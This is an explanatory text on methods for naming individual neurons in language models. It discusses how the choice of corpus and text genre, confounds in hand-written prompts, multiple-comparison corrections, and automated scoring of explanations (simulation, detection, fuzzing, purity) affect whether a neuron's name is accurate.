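A feature may not mean the same thing in new text, even when the autoencoder is fixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests Gemma 2 features that indicate whether a question is answerable and finds that they transfer inconsistently to other domains.

A corpus can also lack text in which a concept appears. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using 400 million tokens of the Pile and the other using as many tokens of chatbot conversations. They looked for features related to refusal using a "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

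A single feature from the chat autoencoder approximated this direction better than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder combined. The chat feature activated at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature from the Pile autoencoder seemed to respond to harm in general, often activating on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the autoencoder to learn a feature for them. They trained only one autoencoder per corpus, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the random seed.

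A neuron that responds to harmful requests would exist whatever corpus the researcher used. But if she searched only the Pile, the neuron's top windows might be news reports about bombings, and she might name it "violence".

### What web corpora contain

Many of the corpora researchers use to name neurons come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4 is a filtered copy of the archive's April 2019 snapshot, with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that C4's largest source was Google's patent website. Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers were also among the biggest sources. Some of the patents are machine translations, and some are scans with recognition errors, so a neuron that responds to garbled text could easily get a name about inventions. About 51% of the pages were hosted in the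 United States, and India had only 3.4% as many.

C4's filters remove certain kinds of text almost completely. They drop every line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and they drop every document with fewer than five sentences. Most headings, menus, lines of verse and lines of code would fail these tests. So would ingredient lists, which a researcher might want as contrast windows for a neuron that seems to respond to recipes.

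Another filter drops any document that contains a word from a list of offensive terms. It removes about 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. They estimated that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4, so a neuron that responds to this dialect would probably be named for something else.

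The Pile is more varied. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) gives its unweighted size as 825 GiB, including 227 GiB of web pages from Common Crawl and 95 GiB of code from GitHub. The rest includes scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and court opinions. Code breaks into more tokens per byte than prose, so these sizes understate code's share of the windows when a program ranks windows of equal token length. According to *The Pile* (2021), GitHub has about 0.44 tokens per byte and the Common Crawl part about 0.23. GitHub therefore has 42% as many bytes as the web pages but about 81% as many tokens and windows.

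*The Pile* also lists the most frequent 13-token sequences in Common Crawl. Rows of dashes, asterisks and exclamation marks rank highest, and broken HTML, forum notices and advertising text appear further down. The duplicate filter on the lists of top-activating windows matters most for text like this.

OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to. FineWeb is a newer selection of pages from Common Crawl. The public snippets for Llama-3-8B's neurons come entirely from FineWeb's educational pages, so the neuron that seemed to respond to highly intelligent and successful people might also respond to successful footballers or pop singers.

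Chat transcripts are largely missing from C4 and the Pile, whose text dates from 2020 or earlier, before chatbots based on language models became common. A researcher who studies a chat model should add a corpus of conversations, as Choi and colleagues did.

### Ranking within each genre

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the ranking on a second corpus. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) concludes from the BERT study that researchers should either choose the corpus well or confirm the name on several. The second corpus has to contain a different kind of text. C4 and FineWeb both come from Common Crawl, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between C4 and a corpus of novels, code or chat. The choice of corpus also affects how well a name scores.

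Alternatively, the researcher can divide one varied corpus by genre and keep a separate top list for each. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), every document in the Pile has a source label and every document in C4 has a web address, but OpenWebText has neither, so the researcher would need a classifier to sort it by genre. She could train it on the Corpus of Online Registers of English, whose categories Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues merged into eight, including news, opinion, sports reports, personal blogs and discussion. Only 214 of the roughly 23,300 texts they used are instructional.

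With eight genres, the top lists for Llama-3-8B would take up about 2.8 gigabytes instead of 350 megabytes. Each list also needs its own contrast windows, matched on genre.

Every list will be full, even for a genre in which the neuron is never really active. The researcher should therefore check the activations before naming anything and record "inactive" where the highest peak is below her floor. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that when they compared the top ten sentences from two corpora for the same neuron, the activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, so a top ten from the pooled corpora would have come from only one of them.

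### How much of the activation depends on genre

A single number can show how strongly a neuron's activation depends on genre. The researcher draws random windows from each genre, without regard to activation, and notes the peak activation *a* in each. The between-genre share is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar a_g-\bar a)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of windows from genre *g*, ā<sub>g</sub> is their mean activation and ā is the mean over all windows. The share is 0 if every genre has the same mean, and 1 if all windows within a genre have the same activation but the genres differ.

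Here are two invented neurons, with four windows per genre:

| | Source code | News | Forum posts | Between-genre share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 94% |
| Neuron B | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 4, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 7% |

For neuron A, the genre means are 7, 1 and 1, and the overall mean is 3. The numerator is 4 × (16 + 4 + 4) = 96. Variation within genres adds 2 per genre, so the denominator is 96 + 6 = 102 and the share is 96/102. For neuron B, the genre means are 2, 3 and 1, and the share is 8/112.

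Even if genre has no effect, the expected share due to chance is (*G* − 1)/(*N* − 1) for *G* genres and *N* windows. That is 18% for the 12 windows here, so neuron B shows no sign of a genre effect. With 1,000 windows per genre, the expected share would be below 0.1%. As in the top lists, each window should come from a different document.

A neuron's share also depends on the mix of genres. If code made up 1% of the windows instead of a third, neuron A's share would fall from 94% to about 42%, even though the neuron would behave the same way. Using equal numbers of windows from each genre makes the shares of different neurons comparable.

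A low share doesn't guarantee that one name will fit everywhere. Neuron B's peaks might occur at function names in code and at dates in news. The averages would still be similar, so the share would miss exactly the kind of change that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. The researcher needs both the share and the separate top lists:

| Between-genre share | Names from the separate lists | What to do |
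|---|---|---|
| low | the same | keep the name |
| low | different | look for a broader name, or give one name per genre |
| high | the same | keep the name if the trigger is simply more common in some genres |
| high | no clear name within the active genre | test the genre itself as the name |

### When genre is the right name

Some neurons track the kind of text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found many in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, including neurons for code, religious text and astronomy. Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth English from American English.

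Gibson found these neurons mainly from the model's weights, instead of ranking a corpus. Several attention heads in the first layer spread their attention widely over the preceding text and depend only weakly on what it contains. Together, they give each neuron something close to a weighted average of that text. Their contribution to neuron *j* is approximately

$$\sum_i p_i\, c_j(x_i)$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the weight for position *i* and *c*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is a fixed amount for the token there. Gibson could therefore compute *c* for every token in the vocabulary and read off which ones raise or lower the neuron's input. For neuron 704, "favour", "programme", "London" and "BBC" raise it, while "favor", "program", "Texas" and "GOP" lower it.

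The method still needs one text for calibration, because the weights in each attention head have to add up to one and the scaling depends on the text. But neuron 704 wasn't active on the calibration text, so its name can't be an accident of that text's subject. The approximate contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the real ones on 1,000 texts from OpenWebText. They were less accurate for text with an unusual proportion of common words, such as the Bible.

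Gibson considers this approach less vulnerable to the BERT illusion because the result comes from the model, not from a data set. That is an advantage, but the approach covers only part of a first-layer neuron's input. It is also much harder to apply to models with rotary position encodings, such as Llama.

The weights also leave the name of neuron 704 uncertain, because the tokens that raise its activation include both British spellings and British places. It could be responding to the variety of English, the subject or both. Testing it on an American article about London and a British article about Texas would help distinguish these possibilities. Neuron 300 also seems to respond to British English, so a precise name for either neuron would have to state how they differ.

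A search of C4 might have missed that neuron 704 responds to British spelling. If its top windows were all cricket reports, a researcher could name it "cricket". Listing the top windows separately for sport, politics and recipes would correct the mistake, because British spelling occurs in all three. Separate lists would be less helpful for a neuron that responds to all source code, because comparing windows within a genre hides the difference between code and other text. For that neuron, the researcher should compare code with other text, including prose that contains braces or semicolons, to find out whether it responds to the genre or only to the punctuation.

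## How hand-picked prompts differ from corpus windows

Writing prompts for a concept and looking for neurons that respond to them is neuron search, not naming. In practice people mix the two up, and soon call a neuron that responds more to apologies than to other sentences "the apology neuron". Whether that name is accurate depends on how the apologies differ from the other sentences, including in ways the researcher didn't intend.

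### The procedure step by step

Suppose she wants to find neurons for apologies.

1. She writes 50 prompts that contain an apology, such as "I'm sorry I missed your call", and 50 that don't, such as "The train leaves at nine".
2. She runs all 100 through the model and records every neuron's activation at one position, usually the last token.
3. For each neuron, she subtracts the average without an apology from the average with one, and divides by the typical spread *s* within the two groups:

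$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{with}}-\bar a_{\text{without}}}{s}$$

4. She ranks all the neurons by *d* (known as Cohen's *d*) and calls the top 20 "apology neurons".

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used a version of this to look for neurons that track the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Their inputs were the 60 short statements of a personality questionnaire, 12 for each trait. They put each statement into the same prompt, which asks the model to name the trait, and recorded the values of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MLP units before the activation function at the final token. These values are presumably the gate sum alone, not the neuron's full activation. For each trait, they ranked the units by how well they separated its 12 statements from the other 48, and in one analysis they kept the top 1,000.

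### What else differs between the prompts

In the apology example, most of the prompts with an apology contain the word "sorry", are in the first person, mention something that went wrong, and often have an apostrophe. If they are also longer, the last token comes later in the text. Any of these confounds could produce a high *d*, and the researcher can't tell from the ranking which one did. She can write matched prompts, much as she would choose matched contrast windows, but only for the differences she has thought of.

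Even changing a single word in a prompt can change more than the property being tested. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, used sentences about social groups in which only one word varies, for example from the stereotyped "dirty" to its opposite "clean" or the unrelated "paper". This controls grammar and length almost perfectly, but a unit that responds to dirt would respond to these sentences just as one that responds to stereotypes would. Distinguishing them would require sentences in which "dirty" describes something other than a social group, such as a floor.

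Prompts that a researcher selects rather than writes can have the same problem. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, looked for a representation of fear in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to test how that representation affects the model's judgments of earthquake damage. The inputs were photographs that people had labelled by emotion. Zhou first removed duplicates and any image that seemed to show damaged buildings, disasters or similar scenes, which eliminated 45% of the fear images but only 7% of the happy ones. Without this step, a neuron that responds to rubble could easily have ended up on the list of fear neurons.

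Zhou also checked whether the remaining images had the intended properties. Fear was supposed to involve more arousal than sadness, but annotators rated the fear images lower on average (3.41 versus 3.75 on a scale from 0 to 6). A contrast between these two classes would therefore not have isolated high arousal. Written prompts should be checked the same way, ideally by someone who doesn't know which group each prompt belongs to.

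### Where to read the activation

A corpus ranking records the neuron at every token. With prompts, the researcher usually picks one position, and that choice can decide the result.

Zhou gave the model each photograph with the same question, which offered four emotions to choose from. Zhou then trained linear classifiers to predict the photograph's label from the model's internal vector at each layer, and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the four classes. At layer 0, before the model has done any real processing, balanced accuracy was 0.661 at the first token of the answer and 0.250, the same as guessing, at the last token of the prompt.

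The first answer token is part of the model's own answer, so a classifier can recover the emotion from the word itself. The last prompt token is identical for every photograph, and at layer 0 it hasn't received any information from the image. Someone who tested only the answer token might have concluded that the model represents emotion from its first layer. These accuracies are for classifiers that use the whole vector, but ranking single neurons at the answer token would have the same problem, because neurons that respond to the word "fear" would look like neurons for frightening scenes.

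The last prompt token is a better choice, but it isn't neutral, because the later layers are already computing the answer there. In Harada and Hamada's study, the prompt ends with a list of the five trait names and a request for one of them, so some of the "Extraversion" units may only help produce the word "Extraversion". Harada and Hamada could have tested this by reading the units at the end of the statement, before the final request, or by requesting a number instead of a trait name.

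Reading only the last token can also miss a neuron. In the prompt "Stir until the sauce thickens", the invented "until" neuron peaks on the second word, and its activation may be back near zero by "thickens". If the researcher doesn't know where to look, she should record the activation at every position and compare both the maximum and the last-token value, though this gives her more comparisons to account for.

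### Winners by chance

If none of Llama-3-8B's neurons responded to apologies at all, a test on each would still give about

$$458{,}752 \times 0.001 \approx 459$$

neurons with a *p*-value below 0.001. They would also look impressive. With 50 prompts in each group, chance alone would give the best neuron a *d* of nearly 1, which most researchers would call a large effect.

The same arithmetic applies to rankings that don't use *p*-values. If every unit in Harada and Hamada's study had ranked the 60 statements at random, the top 1,000 units for a trait would still separate its statements from the others with an AUROC above about 0.77, and the best would reach about 0.93. Harada and Hamada used average precision, a related score, and reported no chance level for the selection, so it is hard to tell how many of their 1,000 units track the trait rather than score high by chance.

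They also found that the top 10% of units for one trait overlapped with the top 10% for another far less than two random sets would, and they concluded that many of the units are specific to one trait. Part of this comes from the ranking method. When the Extraversion statements rank at the top for a unit, there is less room there for other traits' statements. Even if units ranked the statements at random, the overlap would be only about 40% of that between two independent sets (calculated for AUROC, though average precision should behave similarly).

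Selecting a fixed share or number of top-scoring neurons produces a list even when there is nothing to find. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons that respond differently to different languages, using samples of 100,000 tokens per language from Wikipedia. It sets its cut-off at a percentile of all neurons' scores, so some neurons will nearly always pass it, however weak the differences are.

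Two corrections are standard. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 458,752 neurons, limiting the chance of even one false winner to 5% means requiring a *p*-value below about 0.0000001. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses this correction to look for concept neurons in a model for tabular data. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false winners among all winners. If 1,000 neurons have a *p*-value below 0.00011, about 50 of them are expected by chance, or 5% of the list. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends this correction for exploratory work with many variables.

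Neurons are correlated, so false winners tend to come in groups, and their actual number can be far from 459. To see how many winners chance usually produces, one can shuffle the labels "with" and "without" among the prompts many times and repeat the whole selection each time. Shuffling the labels keeps the correlations between neurons.

Testing the selected neurons on new prompts is even better. Zhou used 211 images per class to rank the neurons, another 70 to choose the settings, and a final 70 for a single test. Of 459 neurons selected by chance, on average fewer than one would pass a second test at the same threshold. But a second test wouldn't catch a wrong name if the new prompts had the same confound as the first set, so the researcher should vary their wording and format.

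The choice of score also matters. For each unit, D'Souza divided the activation on the stereotyped word by the activation on each of the other two words, then averaged the two ratios. The units were the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention and feed-forward layers and the entries of its input embeddings, so they weren't MLP neurons in the sense used here. The highest ratio was 707,766. A ratio this large mostly reflects a denominator close to zero. For example, an activation of 0.7 divided by 0.000001 gives 700,000. As written, the formula also gives a high score to a unit with activations of −2 on the stereotyped word and −0.001 on the others, even though its activation is lower on the stereotyped word.

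The average ratio can exceed 1 even when no unit prefers stereotypes, although D'Souza treats an average of 1 as the sign of no preference. For example, if a unit's activation is 1 on one word and 2 on the other, in random order, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. When D'Souza set the 100 top-scoring feed-forward outputs to zero one at a time, the likelihood of the stereotyped word fell by only 0.03% on average, and for 41 of them it rose. D'Souza suggests that stereotypes are spread over many units, which may be true, but a score that ranks units highly because of tiny denominators would give much the same result.

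### Melville and a machine-written imitation

A larger set of text doesn't remove these problems if the two sides still differ in many ways. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons in GPT-2 Medium that respond to good literary prose. Enkhbayar compared Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* (1853), about 14,000 words long, with a GPT-4 imitation of the same length. Both texts were cut into 512-token segments. Enkhbayar then averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a segment and ranked the neurons in the last eight layers by Cohen's *d*.

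Of the 32,768 neurons, 27,122 differed between the two texts at *p* < 0.05. Chance alone would produce about 1,640, so chance false positives can't explain most of the result. But with about 150 segments per text, a *d* of only 0.22 is enough to pass, and two texts by different writers can easily differ that much for many reasons.

The segments aren't independent either. According to the paper, 156 came from Melville and neighbouring ones shared 128 tokens, but that would require about 60,000 tokens, roughly three times the story's length. The figures fit if each segment began 128 tokens after the previous one. Most tokens would then appear in four segments, and the test would count the same text several times. The largest *d* is also inconsistent, at 1.4 in the abstract and 3.12 in the tables, and the methods describe a strict Bonferroni correction while the results use *p* below 0.05.

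The top contexts suggest a simpler name than "literary prose". Three of the highest-ranked neurons, including the first, activate on short words such as "said", "made", "took" and "put". Others activate at commas and conjunctions. Enkhbayar notes that Melville uses more short words than the imitation, which tends to use words like "proceeded" and "accomplished". Because the activations are averaged over whole segments, a neuron that responds to "said" will appear selective for whichever text contains more of that word.

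Enkhbayar took these contexts only from the Melville text, and agrees that no single neuron represents literary style as a whole. Checking the same neurons on a web corpus would show whether they also activate on "said" in football reports. If they do, "short common verbs" is the better name. Some of the neurons may also be responding to familiar text. GPT-2 had probably seen the story in training, because it reproduced several phrases from Melville's next lines when it continued the opening.

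Enkhbayar also set the neurons to zero while the model generated text. Zeroing 50 of them in layer 21 raised a style score from 0.793 to 0.997, although zeroing one or five lowered it. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons active on literary text may hinder writing it. However, the score is based only on short words, sentence length and comma density, and the model wrote from three prompts with random sampling. The changes in score could be mostly noise, and the neurons may have little to do with literary quality.

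### What prompts do better

Prompts have an advantage over corpus windows because the researcher can change the text. If she changes only "until" to "because" in a window and the activation drops from 6 to 0.2, the edit caused the drop. Reading more windows can't show what caused a difference in activation, since any two windows differ in many ways.

Pairs of nearly identical prompts also need less data. Suppose activations vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.9 because they share most of their text. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of

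$$2\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.9$$

compared with about 2.8 for two unrelated prompts. Since the number of prompts needed depends on the square of this, pairs need only about a tenth as many.

The researcher can also write text that hardly exists on the web, such as a recipe in the style of a court judgment, to separate properties that nearly always occur together. And she can study concepts that a corpus almost never contains. If a request appears once in ten million windows, a run over 4 million windows will probably miss it, but she can write 50 versions in an hour. However, she can't learn from these prompts what else activates the neuron.

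### Prompts drawn at corpus rates

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tries to keep this control without fixing every detail by hand. The concepts are constructs of the programming language Python, such as the `for` loop, and the model is OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 MLP neurons. A program generates the prompts from a "declared distribution", a written list of the properties that may vary and how often each value should occur. The rates come from about 253,000 Python files. Wilam compares this with the two usual ways of choosing inputs:

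| Property | Template | Corpus sample | Declared distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the construct in its role | fixed | present, uncontrolled | fixed (set A) |
| its token in another role | rarely included | uncontrolled | fixed (set B) |
| names, nesting, length, surrounding code | fixed | uncontrolled | drawn at corpus rates and logged |
| neighbouring constructs | fixed or absent | uncontrolled | drawn at corpus rates, matched between A and B |
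| the neuron's ordinary behaviour | not measured | not separated | measured on ordinary code (set C) |
| a repeated draw | the same prompts | another sample | a second set, which gives the noise |

All three columns describe ways of searching for a concept chosen in advance. Wilam objects to corpus samples because nobody can describe the population they come from and because there is nothing to subtract. This objection applies to studies that only average over passages containing a concept, and much less to naming neurons with good contrast windows.

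For the `for` loop, set A contains loops in varied code, and set B contains the word "for" in a comment, a string or a name, or in another grammatical role. Set C is ordinary code. The program reads each neuron at the construct's first token, so here at "for". It converts each activation *x* into units of that neuron's ordinary variation and subtracts the average for set B from the average for set A:

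$$z=\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad \text{profile}=\bar z_A-\bar z_B$$

The mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ come from set C. Suppose a neuron averages 2.9 on loops and 2.4 on the other uses of "for". If σ₀ is 0.25, its profile entry is 2, which is a strong response. If σ₀ is 10, the entry is 0.05, which is negligible. Wilam measures μ₀ and σ₀ separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far into the prompt it is, because a neuron's usual activation depends on both.

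The program makes the whole set of prompts twice, using the same basic shapes of each construct but new names and surroundings. The distance between the two resulting profiles is the noise unit:

$$\text{distance}=\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

where cos is the cosine similarity of the profiles. Its median over the 188 constructs was 0.986, so the reading is very repeatable. As another check, Wilam shuffled the labels A and B. For the 31 constructs in this test, the real profile was typically about 11 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

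The profiles depend much more on the mix of prompts. When Wilam changed the proportions of the logged properties, the median profile moved by 2.34 noise units, and only 4 of the 188 stayed within one unit. A neuron's score for a construct depends on the kind of code around it, just as a name can change with the genre of a corpus. The 2.34 figure may be too large, because the two draws share their basic shapes and so underestimate the full noise. Wilam points this out and uses a different method for confidence intervals.

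Some confounds also remained. Sets A and B should contain the same neighbouring constructs, and the design allowed the frequency of each to differ by at most 0.15. But for each of the eight statements that can contain other code, the largest difference was between 0.19 and 0.68. Correcting the differences was possible for only two statements, and it moved the profile by 2.95 noise units for `for` and 5.50 for `with`. Handwritten prompts that nobody has checked in this way probably have larger imbalances.

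The profile can still separate a word from its role. Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries a construct's carriers. The two draws for the `for` loop shared 87% of their carriers, whereas two random sets of this size would share 5%. The carriers of `for` as a loop and `for` inside a comprehension (a compact way of building a list) shared only about 25%, so many of these neurons respond to more than the written word. But a carrier set always has 7,373 members, and even in an untrained copy of the model the two draws typically shared 28%, far above 5%.

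To test whether the model uses the carriers, Wilam set them all to zero and measured how well the model predicted tokens that the grammar fixes, in the 16 constructs where this was possible. Zeroing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets of the same size (95% interval 0.10 to 0.70), which corresponds to cutting the probability of the correct token by about a third. The effect was above the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs and was largest for `try`, at 5.95 nats.

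The carriers therefore help the model's predictions, but the test doesn't show that they are specific to their construct. They are concentrated among neurons that carry many constructs, and removing such neurons would probably harm predictions almost anywhere in the code. Removing the carriers of a different construct would be a stricter control than removing a random set.

The method tests only for constructs that the researcher named in advance. A neuron that encodes none of them may respond to something the prompts don't contain. Wilam also had to leave out 11 recent additions to Python because the reference files had too few examples to set the rates, so the method loses some of the advantage that prompts usually have for rare concepts. To apply the method to ordinary language, someone would have to decide what counts as each word "out of its role". So far, Wilam has tested only one model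 and one programming language.

### Combining the two procedures

Wilam regards profiles and sparse autoencoders as complementary, because an autoencoder can suggest concepts and a profile can test them. Corpus windows and prompts can complement each other in the same way. A researcher is unlikely to think of writing prompts for "until" after an imperative verb before seeing it in a list of top-activating windows. Once the windows have suggested a name, prompts are the quickest way to find out which part of the text causes the activation.

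If the hand-picked prompts and the corpus windows point to the same concept, the neuron's name has good support, provided that the prompts aren't copies of the top windows. For example, if the top windows are all recipes with imperatives, and every prompt written to include an imperative is also a recipe, the researcher can't tell from either procedure whether the neuron responds to imperatives or to recipes. The prompts should use subjects and wording that don't appear in the windows, and their activations should reach the range on which the researcher based the name.

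If the prompts suggest a concept that is missing from the top windows, the researcher should look up the prompts' activations in the tally from the corpus run. Suppose the activation averages 1.5 on prompts with the concept and 0.2 on those without it, but 3% of all windows exceed 1.5 and the highest peak at 9. The concept is at most a weak trigger, and the neuron should be named for whatever produces the activations near 9. If prompts with the concept also reach 9, the concept may be rare in the corpus, and the researcher should search a corpus where it is more common.

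A neuron can also separate the prompts well and still respond mostly to something else. Suppose it activates on 90% of prompts with the concept and 1% of those without, the same rates hold on the web, and one web window in 10,000 contains the concept. In a million windows, it will activate on 90 that contain the concept and about 10,000 that don't. This may partly explain why the neurons Shabalin and Piotrowski selected separated two-word phrases so well but almost never had the phrase in their top window.

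In other cases, the neuron does respond to the attribute in the prompts, but a name based on that attribute is too narrow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* scores neurons on how well they separate prompts about size, speed and other attributes, and lists a description of each neuron beside its score. One neuron has an AUROC of 1.000 for size and a matching description, which mentions the tokens "largest", "biggest" and "size". Another has an AUROC of 0.889 for size, but its description is the Italian word "più", meaning "more". A similar neuron for "más" and "più" has the same score for speed. Since these words form comparatives such as "bigger" and "faster", "comparison" is probably a better name for both neurons than "size" or "speed". Prompts that compare prices or ages would test this.

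The windows may also show a clear pattern that the prompts don't reproduce. The researcher can then take a top-activating window, confirm that it activates the neuron when she enters it as a prompt, and change it step by step into one of her own prompts. If the activation disappears when she cuts the first 40 tokens, the neuron depends on a longer context than her prompts had. If it disappears when she replaces a word that the name doesn't mention, the name is wrong or incomplete. If it never disappears, she was probably reading the activation at the wrong position.

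## Testing the name on held-out windows

The researcher wrote the name to fit windows she had already read, so a good fit there is weak evidence that the name is right. A proper test needs windows she kept back. She or a language model predicts from the name alone where the neuron is active in those windows, then compares the predictions with the recorded activations. The held-out windows should come from documents she hasn't read, and she should remove near-copies, because a cookie notice that appears in both sets doesn't test the name on new text.

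### Explain, simulate and score

Most automated tests derive from a study OpenAI published in May 2023. It covered all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and had three steps.

1. **Explain.** The researchers ran 50,000 to 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through the model (accounts differ on the number). GPT-4 received excerpts from among the 20 that most activated a neuron and wrote a name.
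2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then received only the name and some other excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the real ones *a* over all tokens *t*:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here is the calculation for two names of the invented "until" neuron, on a single short window:

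| | Simmer | until | the | sauce | thickens | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real activation | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| predicted from "*until* after an imperative verb" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| predicted from "cooking" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 | −0.72 |

Predicting 8 instead of 6 barely affects the score, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. Each prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the simulating model gives to each. The need for these probabilities has limited who can repeat the test. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows OpenAI's procedure for sparse-autoencoder features but simulates with GPT-3.5, because OpenAI's public interface didn't return the probabilities for GPT-4.

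OpenAI scored each name on ten excerpts, five from the top of the ranking and five drawn at random. David Atkinson and Sheridan Feucht explain why in their 2024 course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Most neurons are active so rarely that a random sample contains few activations or none. If one excerpt in 200 activates the neuron, a random sample of five will contain no activations 97.5% of the time, leaving almost nothing for the predictions to correlate with. The mixture also helps with polysemantic neurons. Their top excerpts often show only one meaning, so a short name can score well even if it would fail on the neuron's full range. Paulo and colleagues describe the mixture as a way to reduce variance with little computation, but one that introduces a bias.

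OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose names scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that the name accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. A later count puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The vast majority of names scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models, but rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its own name, checked the neuron's activations on them and revised the name. People also preferred the higher-scoring names. But the names were often too broad, as Leo Gao, one of the researchers, first noticed.

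The researchers also searched layer 10 for directions, meaning weighted sums of neurons, that would be easier to name. They alternated between naming a direction and adjusting its weights to raise the score. The directions averaged 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the neurons. Any procedure that optimises the score directly should produce some of this gain, so a given score is weaker evidence of meaning for these directions than for a neuron.

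### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Simulation takes a lot of computation because it requires a prediction for every token. Some researchers still use it, as Choi and colleagues did to score their names for Llama's neurons, but many now ask the judge simpler questions. Paulo and colleagues argue that a name should work as a yes-or-no classifier. A sparse-autoencoder feature is zero on nearly all text, so it varies mostly in whether it is active, and much less in how strongly. The argument is weaker for gated neurons, which count as active only relative to the floor the researcher sets.

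In **detection**, the judge reads the name and a whole window and decides whether the window activates the neuron. The usual summary is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{active windows accepted}}{\text{active windows}}+\frac{\text{inactive windows rejected}}{\text{inactive windows}}\right)$$

If the judge accepts 8 of 10 active windows and rejects 9 of 10 inactive ones, its accuracy is 0.85. If the judge instead gives a probability for each window, the researcher can compute an AUROC. EleutherAI's first version used five active windows from each decile of the activation range and 20 random inactive ones. Because the judge gives only one answer per window, detection can cover weak activations as well as strong ones with little extra computation.

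**Fuzzing** tests individual tokens. The judge sees windows with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are right. For the "until" neuron, "Simmer «until» the sauce thickens" is correctly marked, and "Simmer until the «sauce» thickens" is not. The researcher scores the answers as in detection.

Together the two tests can show what is wrong with a name. The name "the word *until*" would score perfectly on the fuzzing examples above, but in detection the judge would wrongly accept "open until nine". "Instructions" might do well in detection and fail in fuzzing, because it doesn't pick out a token. Paulo and colleagues found that, of their tests, fuzzing agrees best with simulation. They also tried a surprisal score, which measures how much easier a window is for a language model to predict when the name precedes it, but this score agreed least with the others.

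**Purity** comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*. It measures whether the windows that strongly activate a unit all fit its name. A judge rates each window 0 if the named concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. The researchers discard the windows rated 1, sort the rest by activation and compute the average precision:

$$AP=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

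*p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of the first *j* windows in the list that fit the name, and *r*<sub>j</sub> is the share of all fitting windows that are among those first *j*. Suppose seven windows, from the highest activation to the lowest, have the ratings 2, 2, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0. Without the window rated 1, the fitting windows are in first, second and fourth place, where *p* is 1, 1 and 3/4. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92. For a polysemantic neuron, the order might be 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, which gives 0.5. That score is poor because half the windows fit the name, so a random order would give roughly the same.

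Discarding the middle rating makes sense because judges disagree about it most. In a comparison by Puri and colleagues, GPT-4o mini matched 93% of GPT-4o's 0s and 79% of its 2s, but only 45% of its 1s. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has since adopted purity and the other *FADE* tests.

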